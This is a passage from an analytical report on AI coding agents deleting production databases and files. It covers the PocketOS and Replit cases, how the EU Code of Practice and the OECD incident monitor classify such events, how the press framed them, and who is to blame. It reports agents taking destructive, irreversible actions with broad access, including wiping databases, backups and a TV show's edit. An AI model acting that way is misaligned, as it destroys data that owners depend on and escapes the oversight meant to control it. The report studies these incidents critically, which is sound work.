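Thirteen accidents are too few to rank models with any confidence. Suppose two models did the same number of tasks, and one caused nine of the accidents and the other four. If the models were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

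Pathak argues in *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models* that agents fail in production mainly because of poor engineering around them rather than the models' limits. PostgresAI's result supports the point about engineering, since better engineering prevented most of the damage. But the reviewer in this design is also a model, and one that couldn't recognise dangerous changes would presumably have stopped fewer of them.

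### Separate sources of risk in the EU's Code

European Union regulators consider both the model and its surroundings. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances" separately as possible sources of risk. Affordances are roughly what a model's circumstances allow it to do. Capabilities include hacking, working autonomously and using tools, while access to those tools and the level of human oversight are affordances. The chapter also lists weak infrastructure security and using a model for work that doesn't suit it. A company following the chapter therefore can't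 assess a model's risk from its capabilities alone.

The Code separates capability from propensity slightly differently than this report has so far. It counts "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, along with misalignment with human intent. If an agent deletes a database because it mistook it for a test copy, that is usually considered a failure of capability, but the Code would class it as a propensity. This matters little to a company that has to consider both capabilities and propensities anyway, but a researcher who used the Code's categories to study whether skill causes damage would get a misleading answer.

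Under the Code, a company can treat a new model as at least as safe as an older one, and skip some of the work, only if the new model scores no higher on tests of relevant capabilities. The company must also know of no difference in propensities or safety measures that could materially increase the risk. When it runs full tests, it must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use, so a model meant to work in a shell must be tested with one.

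Most accidental deletions would still fall outside the Code's main subject, "systemic" risk, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The PocketOS deletion was hard to reverse, which the Code treats as a contributing factor, but it affected only one small company and its customers, and causing it took little skill.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on its outcome. According to the law firm BCLP's note *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Basing the deadline on the outcome is sensible in an emergency, when officials first need to know how bad the damage is. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing,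 so a report doesn't establish who was at fault.

### What the OECD's monitor records

The OECD's incident monitor also classifies events by outcome, and its definitions don't mention how capable the system was. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes actual harm, including harm to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't.

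The monitor uses news articles, which language models label as describing an incident, a hazard or an unrelated event. If articles about the same event get different labels, the event gets the most common one. When the event is added, another model writes its summary from three of the articles. The monitor collects further articles about the event for only four days.

This method can preserve an early, incomplete account. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes "significant data loss" to the agent and says it deleted all the backups, but Crane had a three-month-old copy elsewhere and Railway later recovered the rest. It also lists real estate among the affected industries, perhaps because PocketOS calls its customers rental businesses, though Crane's account is about car rental.

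The entry has fields for the type of harm, the people affected, the industry and the system's task, but none for permissions, credentials or backups. Readers therefore can't sort the entries to find out whether agents with full access do more damage.

The OECD's proposed reporting form has the same gap, because no question covers permissions, although a person filling in the form could mention them in the description. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory question is how the AI system was related to the incident, and the possible answers include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". For the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon would presumably choose human error, while its anonymous employees might choose direct cause. An optional question covers how much autonomy the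 system had, one of OWASP's three causes.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced the automated reviewer that blocks some of Claude Code's commands. OECD's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* labels the launch a hazard, although the reviewer is a safeguard. Of the ten articles in the entry, five are labelled "hazard" and five "complementary information", which covers background and responses to risk. WebProNews published three of the five hazard articles. The OECD monitor is useful for following what the press reports about AI, but not for ranking models.

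### Headlines about power and stupidity

Journalists and commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from similar accidents. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the event "a terrifying warning about AI agents". A one-line script can delete files just as fast, so the speed doesn't show that the agent was capable.

HackerNoon's *An AI Model Wiped a Production Database* takes the Replit deletion as evidence that agents are "actors" that "make decisions". That is true in the sense that nobody wrote the agent's steps in advance. But the same would be true of an agent that chose commands at random, so it can't show how capable Replit's agent was. The article goes on to blame the way people grant agency to machines without proper limits.

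The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, warning of "the stupidity of overhyped software" and arguing that agents make many mistakes and often fix them with an "insane workaround". Frequent mistakes would be evidence of incompetence if somebody had measured how often agents and people make them on the same work. A single disaster isn't evidence of incompetence, since GPT-5.6 Sol deleted Matt Shumer's files and also earned a High rating for hacking. The workarounds might reflect persistence rather than stupidity.

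Dark Reading's *If AI's So Smart, Why Does It Keep Deleting Production Databases?* implies that a smart enough agent wouldn't delete a database, though skilled engineers at GitLab have done so. According to a summary by the news service daily.dev, the experts in the article mostly blame broad credentials, poor separation between test and live systems, and the lack of approval for destructive actions, rather than the agent's intelligence.

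Other coverage also pairs a headline about the model with an explanation about access. The headline of Antipov's article quotes Claude Opus 5 accepting the blame for destroying a database, while the summary calls the case a lesson in the consequences of unlimited rights. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is more informative because it says that the agent was unsupervised and had access to the production server.

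### Blame and intent

Those explanations are more useful for assigning blame, which depends on who could have prevented the damage and what they knew. Mondoo's *5 lessons from 9 seconds* quotes Brendan Eich, head of the browser company Brave, who saw "multiple human errors" in the PocketOS case. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) points to human design choices about access and backups. Crane spread the blame more widely, writing in a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Agent Designed To Speed Up Company's Coding Wipes Entire Database* that the story was about a whole industry rather than "one bad agent or one bad API".

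When an owner's mistake leads to damage, the model may still be partly at fault. Fortune (2026) traces the loss of Alexey Grigorev's database to a small setup error on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. A more careful agent might have noticed that it was about to delete years of course data and asked for confirmation.

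In an interview for CIO&Leader's *AI Agents Are Already Flying the Plane*, Vrajesh Bhavsar argued that once a company loses control of an agent, "it is no longer a question of intent" but a security incident. That is right for the people responding to the incident, who have to cut off the agent's access and restore the data whatever the agent intended. The developer still needs to know whether the agent misread the situation or understood the limits and ignored them, because the two failures may require different training.
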